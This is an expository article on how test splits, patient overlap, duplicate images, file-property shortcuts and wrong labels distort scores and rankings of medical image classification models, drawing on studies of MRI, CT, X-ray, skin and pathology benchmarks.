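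The choice of test scans can affect a score more than the choice of method. In one set of tests, RED-CNN, a 2017 method, had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a common measure of image quality) of 28.4 decibels on chest scans and 33.2 on abdominal scans. ResNet, a 2018 method, differed from it by less than 0.1 decibels on both. A paper with more abdominal scans in its test set could therefore report a much better score for the same method.

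Eulig and colleagues retrained eight methods on a common split of 150 scans, 15 of them for testing. They tuned all eight with the same automatic search, then trained each ten times with different seeds. None of the newer methods consistently beat RED-CNN on the three standard measures of image quality. The two newest, from 2021 and 2022, were significantly worse on all three measures for the chest, abdomen and head.

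Different splits are only one possible reason the published improvements didn't hold up. Only three of the eight original papers reported any tuning of settings, and some of that tuning left out the competing methods. The ranking also depends on the measure. When the team compared numerical features of texture and brightness instead, DU-GAN, a 2021 method, came first and RED-CNN sixth.

The significance tests on the common split compare ten training runs per method on the same 15 scans, so they account for variation from the seed but not from the choice of scans. ResNet's lead over RED-CNN on chest scans (28.42 against 28.36 decibels) was significant by this test, but it was measured on only five patients' scans and might reverse with five others.

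### When a new split changes little

On larger datasets, scores can vary by only a fraction of a point. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025) trained a model on three random splits of HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images, holding out about 10% each time. Accuracy averaged 87.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the AUROC was 0.926 with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. Balanced accuracy varied more, by 1.7 points, probably because it weights all lesion types equally and the rare types have few test images.

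Three splits are too few to measure the variation well. With about 1,000 test images, evaluation noise alone should produce a standard deviation of about 1 point in accuracy. Even then, three splits would show a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less about one time in seven by chance, so the true variation may well be larger.

How researchers calculate a score also affects how much it varies between splits. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026), balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.5 points across split seeds, partly because each score combined five test sets that together covered all 3,064 images.

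The stability of a score from a single split depends mainly on the number of test cases and on how much the trained models differ. The table applies the variance formula to a method with a mean accuracy of 85%, with a standard deviation for training instability of 0.5 points in the third column and 3 points in the fourth.

| Test cases | Evaluation noise | Total with stable training | Total with unstable training |
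|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Scores vary by less than a point only when the test set has thousands of cases and training is stable. Stability is harder to predict from a dataset's size, because it also depends on the method and its settings. When Eve and colleagues trained four networks to find cancer in images of lymph nodes, three reached accuracies of 60% to 85%, depending on the amount of training data. With the same settings, the fourth, ViT-B/16, stayed between 51% and 59%, little better than guessing.

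Small variations in scores can reverse a small lead. Suppose one method is truly half a point better than another, both train stably, and each paper uses its own split. With 5,000 test cases, the worse method will score higher about 31% of the time. With 156 test cases, as in BreastMNIST, that rises to about 45%.

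## Splits that leak or differ systematically

Averaging over many random splits reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct an error common to all the splits. Suppose researchers have ten images of each patient and assign each image to the training or test set at random. Whichever seed they use, nearly every test image will come from a patient who also has images in the training set. If this overlap raises the score by 4 points, the average over 1,000 splits will also be about 4 points too high, and the narrow spread will make it look reliable.

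Patients don't need many images for this to happen. If a share f of all images goes into the test set and a patient has m images, the chance that a given test image has a companion from the same patient in the training set is roughly

1 − f^(m − 1).

If a random split puts a fifth of the images in the test set, a test image from a patient with two images has an 80% chance that the patient's other image is in the training set. The chance that at least one other image from the same patient is in the training set rises to 96% for a patient with three images and 99.8% for a patient with five.

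### How a model can score without learning the disease

If the same image is in both the training and test sets, a model can memorise its label. Different images of one patient can leak labels in a similar way, because they usually share a diagnosis and a model can recognise the patient, for example by the shape of the skull. Neighbouring slices of one scan are often only millimetres apart, which is a particular problem for segmentation because the outline on one slice is nearly correct for the next.

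Traces of file properties can reveal the diagnosis even when no image or patient appears twice. If the healthy images in a dataset come from one hospital and the sick ones from another, the two hospitals' images may differ in size, compression or brightness. Resizing and compression leave marks in the pixels that a neural network can learn to associate with a diagnosis, even though it doesn't read the file's properties and usually receives every image at the same dimensions.

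After duplicates are removed, the training and test sets can still share patients, and even a split by patient can leave the same hospitals in both. The pathology benchmark WSI-VQA has no test patients in its training set, but *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* found that every hospital in the test set had also supplied training slides. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the features that two pathology models compute, with AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.980. Hospital overlap inflates a score only if knowing the hospital helps with the answer, for example because one hospital sent mostly one type of cancer.

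### Brain scans: different slices of the same patient

Li and Oluwadare measured the effect of patient overlap on a public collection of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, about 13 slices each. The task is to tell three kinds of tumour apart. Each patient has only one kind, so when a patient's slices appear in both the training and test sets, a model can classify the test slices by matching them to that patient's training slices.

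Four networks were trained on two versions of a five-part split. The patient-disjoint version kept all of a patient's slices in one part. The image-level version assigned slices individually, which put 224 of the 233 patients in more than one part. Both versions had the same number of slices of each tumour type in each part, and both used every slice as a test image exactly once, so differences in class mix or in the choice of test images can't explain the gap between the two versions' scores.

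| Network | Balanced accuracy, patient-disjoint | Balanced accuracy, image-level | Gain from overlap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.86% | 98.16% | 4.30 points (2.37 to 6.73) |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.46% | 97.08% | 4.62 (2.80 to 6.85) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.52% | 96.72% | 4.20 (2.38 to 6.31) |
| DenseNet121 | 94.56% | 97.74% | 3.18 (1.43 to 5.28) |

A gain of 3 to 5 points is large when accuracy is already close to 100%. With overlap, ResNet50's average error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%, and every other network's error rate fell by more than half. Overlap also made the networks' confidence seem to match their accuracy more closely, with ResNet50's average gap between the two shrinking from 3.2 points to 0.3. The accuracy gain stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points when Li and Oluwadare retrained ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on three new splits and with two new training seeds.

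The ranking of the networks was less stable than the gain in scores. DenseNet121 led ResNet50 by 0.7 points on the patient-disjoint split, while ResNet50 led by 0.4 points on the image-level split. Neither lead was statistically significant, and the reversal did not recur. DenseNet121 came first in both the patient-disjoint and image-level versions of all three new splits, and on the original image-level split with either new training seed. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 also swapped places, but they were only 0.06 points apart on the patient-disjoint split and were not retrained. The study is good evidence that overlap raises scores, but not that it changes how the networks rank.

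It is also unclear how much the networks gained from the overlap. In a second experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and changed only the training data, adding either other slices from the test patients or an equal number of slices from other patients with the same kind of tumour. With slices from all eligible test patients, ResNet50 gained 5.9 points in one part of the data and 0.2 in another, and DenseNet121 gained 4.5 and 1.9. Only the 5.9-point gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the gains didn't grow steadily with the share of patients involved.

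Slices from one patient show the same head and tumour location and come from the same scanner, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these. The networks still reached a balanced accuracy of about 80% to 93% when the researchers hid the tumour itself. Pituitary tumours grow in one particular place, so the location of the hidden area can reveal the tumour type, and the result doesn't prove that the networks used a shortcut.

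Even the patient-disjoint split may have leaked a little. Some patient IDs differ only in their final letters. If those IDs belong to the same people, the collection has 209 patients, and some of them may have slices in more than one part of the split. Excluding the 734 slices that could be affected raised the estimated gain for ResNet50 to 5.0 points, but it also changed the class mix, because all of those slices showed the same kind of tumour.

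### Chest CT: when most of the score disappears

Patient overlap can have a far larger effect. *CTSCAN* (Ivchenko, 2026) examined a benchmark for outlining three signs of lung disease on chest CT scans: hazy patches, denser patches and fluid around the lung. The benchmark has 10,423 slices from 89 cases, about 117 per case. The original code split the slices at random, so all 89 cases had slices in both the training and test sets.

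Ivchenko trained the same networks with the same settings on this split and on a new one in which no case appears in more than one subset. Most results are averages over three seeds.

| Network | Dice, slices mixed | Dice, cases kept apart | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN | 0.667 | 0.207 | 0.460 |
| FPN, rare findings shown more often | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.461 |
| FPN, different training objective | 0.668 | 0.236 | 0.432 |
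| U-Net | 0.710 | 0.247 | 0.463 |
| FPN, best tuned version (single runs) | 0.681 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

The new test set has only ten cases, the same ones for all three seeds. If the Dice score had a standard deviation of 0.25 across cases, the mean of ten cases would have a standard error of 0.08. A drop of 0.46 is much too large to come from the chance selection of ten hard cases, but its exact size is uncertain. The networks also trained on 70 cases in the new split, compared with all 89 in the old one, which probably accounts for a small part of the drop.

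Scores fell much more for the CT networks than for the brain MRI networks, probably because CT test slices had much closer neighbours in the training set. The brain MRI networks also had less room to improve from overlap, since they already scored above 92% without it.

Earlier experiments also found large effects. According to *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), improper splitting of retinal scans raised the Matthews correlation by up to 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures agreement between predicted and true classes. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* cites an inflation of up to 41 percentage points when small tiles from one patient's tissue appeared in both training and validation data. Both figures are maximums, so a typical effect is smaller.

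### Duplicates in copied collections

Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates in their brain MRI collection, so someone who checked only for duplicates would have accepted a split that inflates scores by several points. But other people have copied this collection into larger ones, where duplicates are common. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited these copies in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. The same four researchers also tested nine networks on the Kermany chest X-rays.

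The most widely used copy, the Nickparvar dataset, has 5,600 training and 1,600 test images from three older collections. Of the test images, 460 (28.8%) have a near-identical image in the training set. In SARTAJ, one of the older collections, 259 of the 394 test images do, and 88 of these are exact copies of a training file.

To find duplicates, the team shrank every image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, subtracted its average brightness and computed the correlation between each pair, counting pairs at 0.98 or above as duplicates. This method found none in the Kermany test images. A common alternative, which compares short codes summarising each image's light and dark areas, flagged 93% of them. Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, so images of different patients often have matching codes. A reported duplicate rate therefore depends heavily on the detection method.

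The copying also undermines external validation. About 83% of SARTAJ's 3,264 images are also in the Nickparvar dataset, so a researcher who trains on Nickparvar and tests on SARTAJ is mostly testing on training images. Removing the overlap leaves only 559 images.

Removing the 460 twins from the Nickparvar test set hardly changed the results. The six best networks gained at most 0.3 points in balanced accuracy, while the three weakest gained 2.0 to 3.3 points. The order of the nine networks stayed the same, except that one tie became a 0.1-point difference.

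Vangala and colleagues conclude that the networks weren't relying on memorised images. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because they rescored the same trained networks on a smaller set of images. If the twins were harder than the other images, that could have offset the advantage of having seen them in training. The team tried to measure the difficulty with two general models that had not been trained on these collections. The twins were 3.5 points easier for one model and 10.1 points harder for the other, so it is still unclear whether the networks relied on memorisation.

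The smaller test set still shares patients with the training set. The team could trace 201 of the original 1,600 test images to a patient, and for 192 of them (95.5%) the training set contained another slice from the same patient. Judging by Li and Oluwadare's results, this overlap may raise scores by several points, so a score can still be too high after duplicates are removed.

### Skin images: why corrected scores can rise

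DermaMNIST is the skin-lesion part of MedMNIST. Its 10,015 images come from HAM10000, which often has several photographs of the same lesion, taken from different angles or at different magnifications. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) found that the images show only 7,470 lesions, and that 641 of these had photographs in both the training and the test set because DermaMNIST was split by image rather than by lesion.

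Some HAM10000 images of the same lesion also have different lesion numbers. The team used software to find the 1,000 most similar pairs of images and checked by eye those with different lesion numbers. They found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion, and seven of those pairs had their two images in different parts of the split.

They corrected the split by moving the affected images into the training set, and called the result DermaMNIST-C. They also built DermaMNIST-E, which has a training set consisting of, or based on, all 10,015 images and takes its validation and test images from a separate collection. The accuracies below are for 28×28-pixel images.

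| Version | Training images | Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 2,005 | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| DermaMNIST-C (corrected) | 8,215 | 1,227 | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| DermaMNIST-E (extended) | 10,015 | 1,511 | 67.6% | 67.4% |

Removing the leakage raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 9 points, although one would expect it to fall. But the correction also enlarged the training set by 17% and removed 39% of the images from the test set. If doctors photograph suspicious lesions more often, those images may have been the difficult ones. Abhishek and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the old and new scores. Their results show that the benchmark had a serious flaw, but not how much the flaw affected accuracy. The two networks are less than a point apart in every version, so the corrections don't reveal a change in ranking either.

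Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases, and many appear more than once, sometimes cropped, mirrored or at a lower resolution. Duplicate-detection software found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95, and a reviewer confirmed 98% of them as duplicates. After merging overlapping pairs, researchers had 2,297 groups of duplicates, some with as many as ten images.

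The original benchmark also had no separate test set. Its makers used the same images to choose the best checkpoint and to compute the final score. Abhishek and colleagues removed duplicates and images that didn't show skin, then divided the remaining 11,394 images into fixed sets of 7,975 for training, 1,139 for validation and 2,280 for testing.

Abhishek and colleagues repeated seven experiments from the original benchmark on the cleaned data. Accuracy fell in three and rose in four. On images that a dermatologist had verified, it fell from 26.7% to 4.7% (10 of 215 images). On a random test set, it rose from 20.2% to 24.1%. The team says the duplicates and the missing test set inflated the original results, but both flaws should have inflated the random-test score too, and that score rose after the cleaning. The team had also searched for new training settings and used different training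 and test images, so the changes in accuracy again don't isolate the effect of leakage.

### File traces and the Kermany chest X-rays

In the Nickparvar brain dataset, the images without a tumour came from one collection and those with a tumour from others. To test how well this difference in source could reveal the label, Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the official test set. Among networks trained on the images themselves, the best reached 0.989 and ResNet-50 reached 0.967. A score of 0.96 on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise tumours.

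Vangala and colleagues ran the same test on the Kermany chest X-rays. In cross-validation within the training pool, the file-only classifier separated pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy of 0.992. On the official test set it scored 0.496, no better than guessing, so the file properties that predict the diagnosis in the training pool don't predict it in the test set.

The official split therefore protects against this shortcut, and a new random split removes the protection. If a researcher pools all 5,856 images and splits them again, about nine in ten of the new test images will come from the old training pool, where file properties nearly determine the diagnosis. The experiment doesn't show that any particular network uses these traces.

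Published scores are consistent with this explanation. Stephen and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.937 in 2019 after pooling and re-splitting the data, and Kundu and colleagues reported 0.988 in 2021 with cross-validation on pooled data. Vangala and colleagues' ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 0.858 on the official test set, which is 8 and 13 points lower. These differences can't be attributed to the split alone because the models also differed. Stephen and colleagues trained a network from scratch, Kundu and colleagues combined three networks, and Vangala and colleagues used a single pretrained network.

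ViT-B/16 has the lowest of these scores, below a network trained from scratch. But when Vangala and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and tested it on the official split, its AUROC was 0.748, far below ViT-B/16's 0.974. Their network isn't the one from 2019, but the result suggests that the ranking across papers is wrong.

Leukaemia detection may have a similar problem. Entries in the original C-NMC 2019 challenge, which used images of blood cells, scored modestly, while later papers that split the data by image reported nearly perfect scores. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that patient overlap between the training and test sets may explain part of the improvement.

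The training and test images in the official Kermany split differ systematically. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the two sets an X-ray came from. Its AUROC was 0.697 overall and 0.898 for normal X-rays, but only 0.542 for telling apart the team's own training and validation sets. The dataset comes with too little information to find the cause.

Because of this difference, a threshold that works well on validation images from the training pool may work poorly on the test images. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.787 with thresholds set on the validation data and 0.870 with thresholds set on the test labels, which would be cheating in a real comparison. The choice of threshold also changed the ranking. ResNet-50 led ViT-B/16 in balanced accuracy, as described earlier, when thresholds were set on the validation data, but at the default threshold of 0.5, ViT-B/16 led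 by 0.742 to 0.709.

One of the paper's main comparisons needs correcting. In its results table, the AUROCs of the eight pretrained networks run from 0.893 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.974 for ViT-B/16, a span of 0.081. But the paper states that they span only 0.026, less than the average change of 0.044 from retraining the whole network instead of just its last layer. Going by the table, the best and worst networks differ by more than the average effect of retraining, though by less than the largest effect, 0.103.

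### When leakage changes the ranking

Suppose a share L of the test images leaks. If a model has an accuracy of p on new images and r on leaked images of the same difficulty, its score is

(1 − L)p + Lr = p + L(r − p).

Leakage boosts a model's test score, and two models swap places if the worse one's boost exceeds the better one's by more than the true gap between them. For example, suppose model A is right on 80% of new images and 85% of leaked ones, while model B is right on 78% of new images and 98% of leaked ones. If 30% of the test images are leaked, A scores 81.5% and B scores 84%, although A is better on new patients.

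Leakage inflated scores by similar amounts when researchers compared similar networks trained in the same way. In the chest CT benchmark, scores for the basic FPN and the U-Net fell by 0.460 and 0.463 when Ivchenko split the data by case instead of by slice, and U-Net stayed ahead by about 0.04 on both splits. The tuned FPN may be an exception. It trailed U-Net by 0.03 on the slice split but led by 0.10 on the case split. The reversal could be real, but it rests on single tuned runs and ten test cases.

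Leakage favours models that memorise individual cases well. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* tested this on tabular datasets by copying test cases into the training data. With 10% duplicates, the gain was smallest for naive Bayes and logistic regression, which can't easily fit single cases. It was largest for nearest-neighbour methods, which store the training cases, and for unrestricted decision trees, which can fit each one exactly. The decision tree's AUROC rose by 0.011 more than logistic regression's with 5% duplicates, and by 0.064 more with 30%. At 30%, the decision tree would therefore appear better than a logistic regression whose true AUROC was 0.05 higher. The study leaves open whether the same pattern holds for images.

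An example from outside medicine suggests that near-duplicates in a dataset can distort comparisons between models. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined datasets of computer programs converted into images so that image models can detect the malicious ones. On the five datasets where removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy, a method that copies the label of the most similar training image lost 17 to 34 points. The neural network lost less, so the duplicates had made the simpler method look more competitive than it was.

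Models can also differ in how many of the test patients were in their training data. This is common among models that answer questions about tissue slides, because their makers mostly draw on the same public archive. On the benchmark SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, the published accuracy is 82.5% for WSI-LLaVA and 81.2% for SlideChat. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* found that 92.3% of the test patients were in WSI-LLaVA's training data and none were in SlideChat's. Overlap doesn't guarantee a high score, since PathGen-LLaVA had an overlap of 94.3% and an accuracy of 46.5%.

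The audit estimated how much WSI-LLaVA benefited from patient overlap by comparing its accuracy on patients in its training data with its accuracy on new patients. In four subsets of the benchmark, accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on patients in the training data. The audit treats the four results as independent, but at least two of the subsets overlap, and all have few new patients. In the largest subset, accuracy was 65.9% on 325 test items from patients in the training data and 62.1% on 58 items from new patients. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −10 to 17 points. If patient overlap raised WSI-LLaVA's overall score by even 2 points, SlideChat would be the better model on new patients, but 58 items are too few to tell whether it did.

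## Wrong labels in medical image datasets

Test scores can be misleading if some of the reference labels are wrong, even when there is no leakage between the training and test sets. The effect on a model ranking depends on how many labels are wrong and which models repeat the errors.

### How images get their labels

Most large chest X-ray collections have labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, which is cheap because the reports already exist. Examples are ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110 X-rays from a hospital in Boston.

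Other labels come from a single doctor. For MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, a radiologist marked each examination as normal or abnormal while writing the usual report. If that radiologist overlooked a fracture and marked the examination as normal, the dataset treats "normal" as the correct answer. When a panel provides the labels, several doctors label the same image independently, and the dataset's makers take the majority answer or ask a senior colleague to settle disagreements.

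A pathologist examining a biopsy under a microscope can see details that a photograph doesn't show, but pathologists disagree too. *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019) describes a study that compared the diagnoses of 187 pathologists with the consensus of three experts on 240 skin biopsies. The pathologists' diagnoses were neither accurate nor reproducible in the middle of the range of severity, from moderately abnormal moles to early invasive melanoma.

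### Labelling chest X-rays from reports

In report-based labelling, a radiologist looks at the X-ray and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. Software then searches the report for words that indicate each finding, such as "pneumonia" or "effusion" (fluid around the lung), checks nearby words for negation or doubt, and converts the result into a label. The label usually applies to the whole examination, so an image can be labelled with a finding that is visible only from another angle.

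Negation causes some of the most obvious errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of an X-ray that the labelling program developed for CheXpert labelled "pneumonia", although the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

Uncertainty is harder to handle because a phrase like "cannot exclude effusion" has no correct yes-or-no translation. CheXpert keeps a separate label for uncertain findings, while ChestX-ray14 often converts them to yes or no. Researchers commonly leave uncertain cases out of model tests, which probably makes the tests easier.

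A keyword can also have two meanings. Emphysema is a lung disease, but subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) found that 86% of the ChestX-ray14 images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin.

Even perfect software can't recover findings that the report omits. Radiologists leave out findings already known from an earlier scan and those that don't matter to the doctor who requested the X-ray.

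### How many chest X-ray labels are wrong

Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14, using two standards. The lenient one accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, and the strict one was closer to normal clinical practice. The table compares the results with the estimates of the dataset's makers, who had tested their software on another collection of X-ray reports.

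| Label | Correct, makers' estimate | Correct, lenient | Correct, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not given | 14% | 10% |

Each label was checked on 50 images, so a figure of 70% has a confidence interval of about 13 points either way. One radiologist made all the judgements. The check also covered only images that had the label, so it can't show how often a finding was present but unlabelled. The 90% accuracy for pneumothorax labels falls to 60% among images without a chest drain. Drains appeared in 80% of the correctly labelled images, often with no visible sign of the collapse they were there to treat.

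The MURA labels were better. On 714 examinations, they matched Oakden-Rayner's assessment for 80% of the abnormal ones and 75% of the normal ones. They marked 92% of the examinations with fractures as abnormal but only 60% of those with worn joints, perhaps because some radiologists consider wear normal at a certain age.

Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was highest for images labelled as having no finding (75% to 85%) and much lower for pneumonia (15% to 45%), pneumothorax (20% to 40%) and lung cancer (15% to 40%).

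The sample had as many images of rare findings as of common ones, so these results don't mean that half the labels in CheXpert are wrong. Weighting each label by its frequency in the larger image sets that Rafferty and Rajan used to train models raises agreement to about 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR and to about 55% and 57% for CheXpert. They had also removed some images of the most common classes from those sets, so agreement across the full datasets may be higher still.

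Rafferty and Rajan then checked the reports for the 70 CheXpert images whose label at least one radiologist had rejected. In 64 of these cases, the report supported the radiologist. The result for MIMIC-CXR was similar (61 of 71, although the paper's categories add up to 74). This suggests that most of the errors arose when software converted the reports into labels. Oakden-Rayner put more of the blame on the reports themselves, at least for ChestX-ray14. Better software can fix only the errors made during conversion.

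### How label errors change scores

Suppose a task has two classes, and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. A model with a true accuracy of a matches the label in two situations: it is right and the label is correct, or it is wrong and so is the label. Its measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

For a second model with a true accuracy of b, the measured gap is

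(a − b)(1 − 2e).

In a two-class task with 10% wrong labels, a true gap of 5 points between two models shrinks to 4, and a perfect model scores only 90%. The better model still has the higher expected score, but its lead is harder to confirm. Whenever the two models give different answers, one of them matches the label, correct or not. Label errors therefore don't change the number of cases that separate the models, so random variation in the gap stays as large while the gap itself shrinks. To compensate, the test set needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many cases, where e is the share of wrong labels, or 1.56 times as many when e is 10%. With many classes, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so the gap shrinks by a factor closer to 1 − e than to 1 − 2e.

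The calculation changes if a model has learned to repeat the label errors. The table shows 1,000 test cases, 100 of them with wrong labels. True accuracy is 90% for model A and 85% for both versions of model B.

| | Model A | Model B, unrelated to the label errors | Model B, copies half of the label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches among 900 correct labels | 810 | 765 | 800 |
| Matches among 100 wrong labels | 10 | 15 | 50 |
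| Measured accuracy | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% | 85% |

If B's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, A leads by 4 points. If B copies half of the errors, it leads by 3 points despite being the worse model. In general, if t is the share of wrongly labelled cases for which a model gives the true answer, then

measured gap = true gap − 2e(t_A − t_B).

In the last column, this is 5 − 0.2 × (90 − 50) = −3 points.

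A benchmark's training and test labels usually come from the same process, so a model can learn such errors and score well by repeating them. A model trained on ChestX-ray14 can learn to call air under the skin "emphysema" and will then do well on the official test set, where a model that recognises the lung disease would do badly. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it would contain the same errors in the same proportion.

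### A demonstration with everyday images

The best-known evidence that label errors can affect rankings comes from outside medicine. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers checked each flagged case selected for review. On average across the datasets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet the figure was 5.8%, but experts also found errors among images that the program hadn't flagged, which suggests a true rate closer to 20%.

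Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the images whose labels were corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last place to first. These images made up 2.9% of the test cases. If their share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

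Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning a dataset's systematic errors. The way they chose the images may also have affected the ranking. They used a ResNet-50 to find ImageNet images that might be mislabelled, and corrected a label only if most workers preferred the network's prediction. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to second, and possibly related networks such as ResNet-18. The study shows that models can rank very differently on wrongly labelled cases than they do overall, but it is weaker evidence that smaller models are better when labels are poor.

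### Scores on other chest X-ray datasets

Testing a model on a different dataset might reveal copied label errors. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven networks on each of four chest X-ray datasets and tested them on all four. Among the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, EfficientNetV2-S had the highest AUROC on that dataset's test images (0.893) and ConvNeXt-B the lowest (0.760). On ChestX-ray14, ConvNeXt-B had the highest (0.741) and EfficientNetV2-S the lowest (0.475, slightly worse than guessing).

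Label errors may have contributed to this reversal, but the datasets also differ in their patients, scanners and image processing. Another network could tell almost perfectly which dataset an X-ray came from. EfficientNetV2-S also fell to 0.510 on CheXpert, whose labels come from the same program as those of MIMIC-CXR, so a change of labelling software can't explain that drop. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact order of the networks is less certain. To measure the effect of labels on a ranking, researchers need to change the labels while keeping the images and models fixed.

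### The same models scored against different labels

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, compared labels based on images with labels based on reports for 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images. Because people did all the labelling, any difference between the two sets of labels comes from the reports and images, not from faulty software.

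Across 12 conditions, 469 of the 794 positive findings in the image labels (59%) were negative according to the reports, and 245 of the 618 positive findings in the reports (40%) were negative according to the images.

The team then scored 21 models, many of them both with and without extra training on about 13,000 X-rays from the same hospitals. For pleural effusion, the image labels and report labels gave nearly the same ranking (Spearman correlation of about 0.96). For atelectasis, the top model on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the top model on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels.

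Some of this reshuffling involved models with such similar scores that small changes altered their order. Scores were especially close among the models that combine images with text and had received extra training. For atelectasis, their rankings on the two sets of labels had a correlation of only 0.21. The best model was clearer overall than for a single condition, since one of these models, MRM, came first on both sets of labels when the team averaged the AUROC over the four most common conditions.

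For consolidation, the mean AUROC was 0.77 on the image labels and 0.71 on the report labels, even though nearly all the models had been trained on reports. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the models mainly copied the habits of report writers. The reports may include conclusions that the radiologist drew from the patient's history, which the X-ray doesn't show.

It also matters which part of a report supplies the labels. Fytas and colleagues labelled 735 examinations from MIMIC-CXR twice, once from the section that describes the image and once from the section that summarises the radiologist's conclusions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

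κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between the two sections, it averaged only 0.31, and the choice of section also changed the model rankings.

### Label errors in skin images

The diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of skin images, came from captions in two online atlases. For *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers with medical knowledge judged whether each image's diagnosis was clearly wrong. Their combined votes marked 32% of the labels as errors.

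That figure is uncertain. Three dermatologists repeated the task on 400 images, and their majority decision matched the crowd's on only 67%. The dermatologists also agreed only moderately with each other about label errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.42, compared with 0.91 for near-duplicate images. The 400 images covered the whole range from clear to doubtful cases, so the 67% may not apply to the whole dataset.

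Near-duplicate images give firmer evidence that some labels are wrong. In Fitzpatrick17k, Abhishek and colleagues found 93 pairs of almost identical images labeled with different diagnoses. Unless the two diagnoses overlap in meaning, at least one label in each pair must be wrong. This method misses errors that both images share.

Smaller datasets, which researchers often reserve for testing, seem to have fewer errors. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) examined six such datasets. A program sorted the images by how suspicious their labels looked, and three experts worked down the list until they had seen 58 acceptable labels in a row.

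| Dataset | Images | Label errors, majority of experts | Label errors, all three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED-NODE | 170 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| PH2 | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| DDI | 656 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Derm7pt | 2,022 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| SD-128 | 5,619 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The low error rates for the larger datasets may be partly due to the search method, because the experts stopped early and the program was poor at finding label errors in Derm7pt and SD-128. For MED-NODE, the estimated error rate is seven times as high when two of the three experts are enough to reject a label as when all three must agree.

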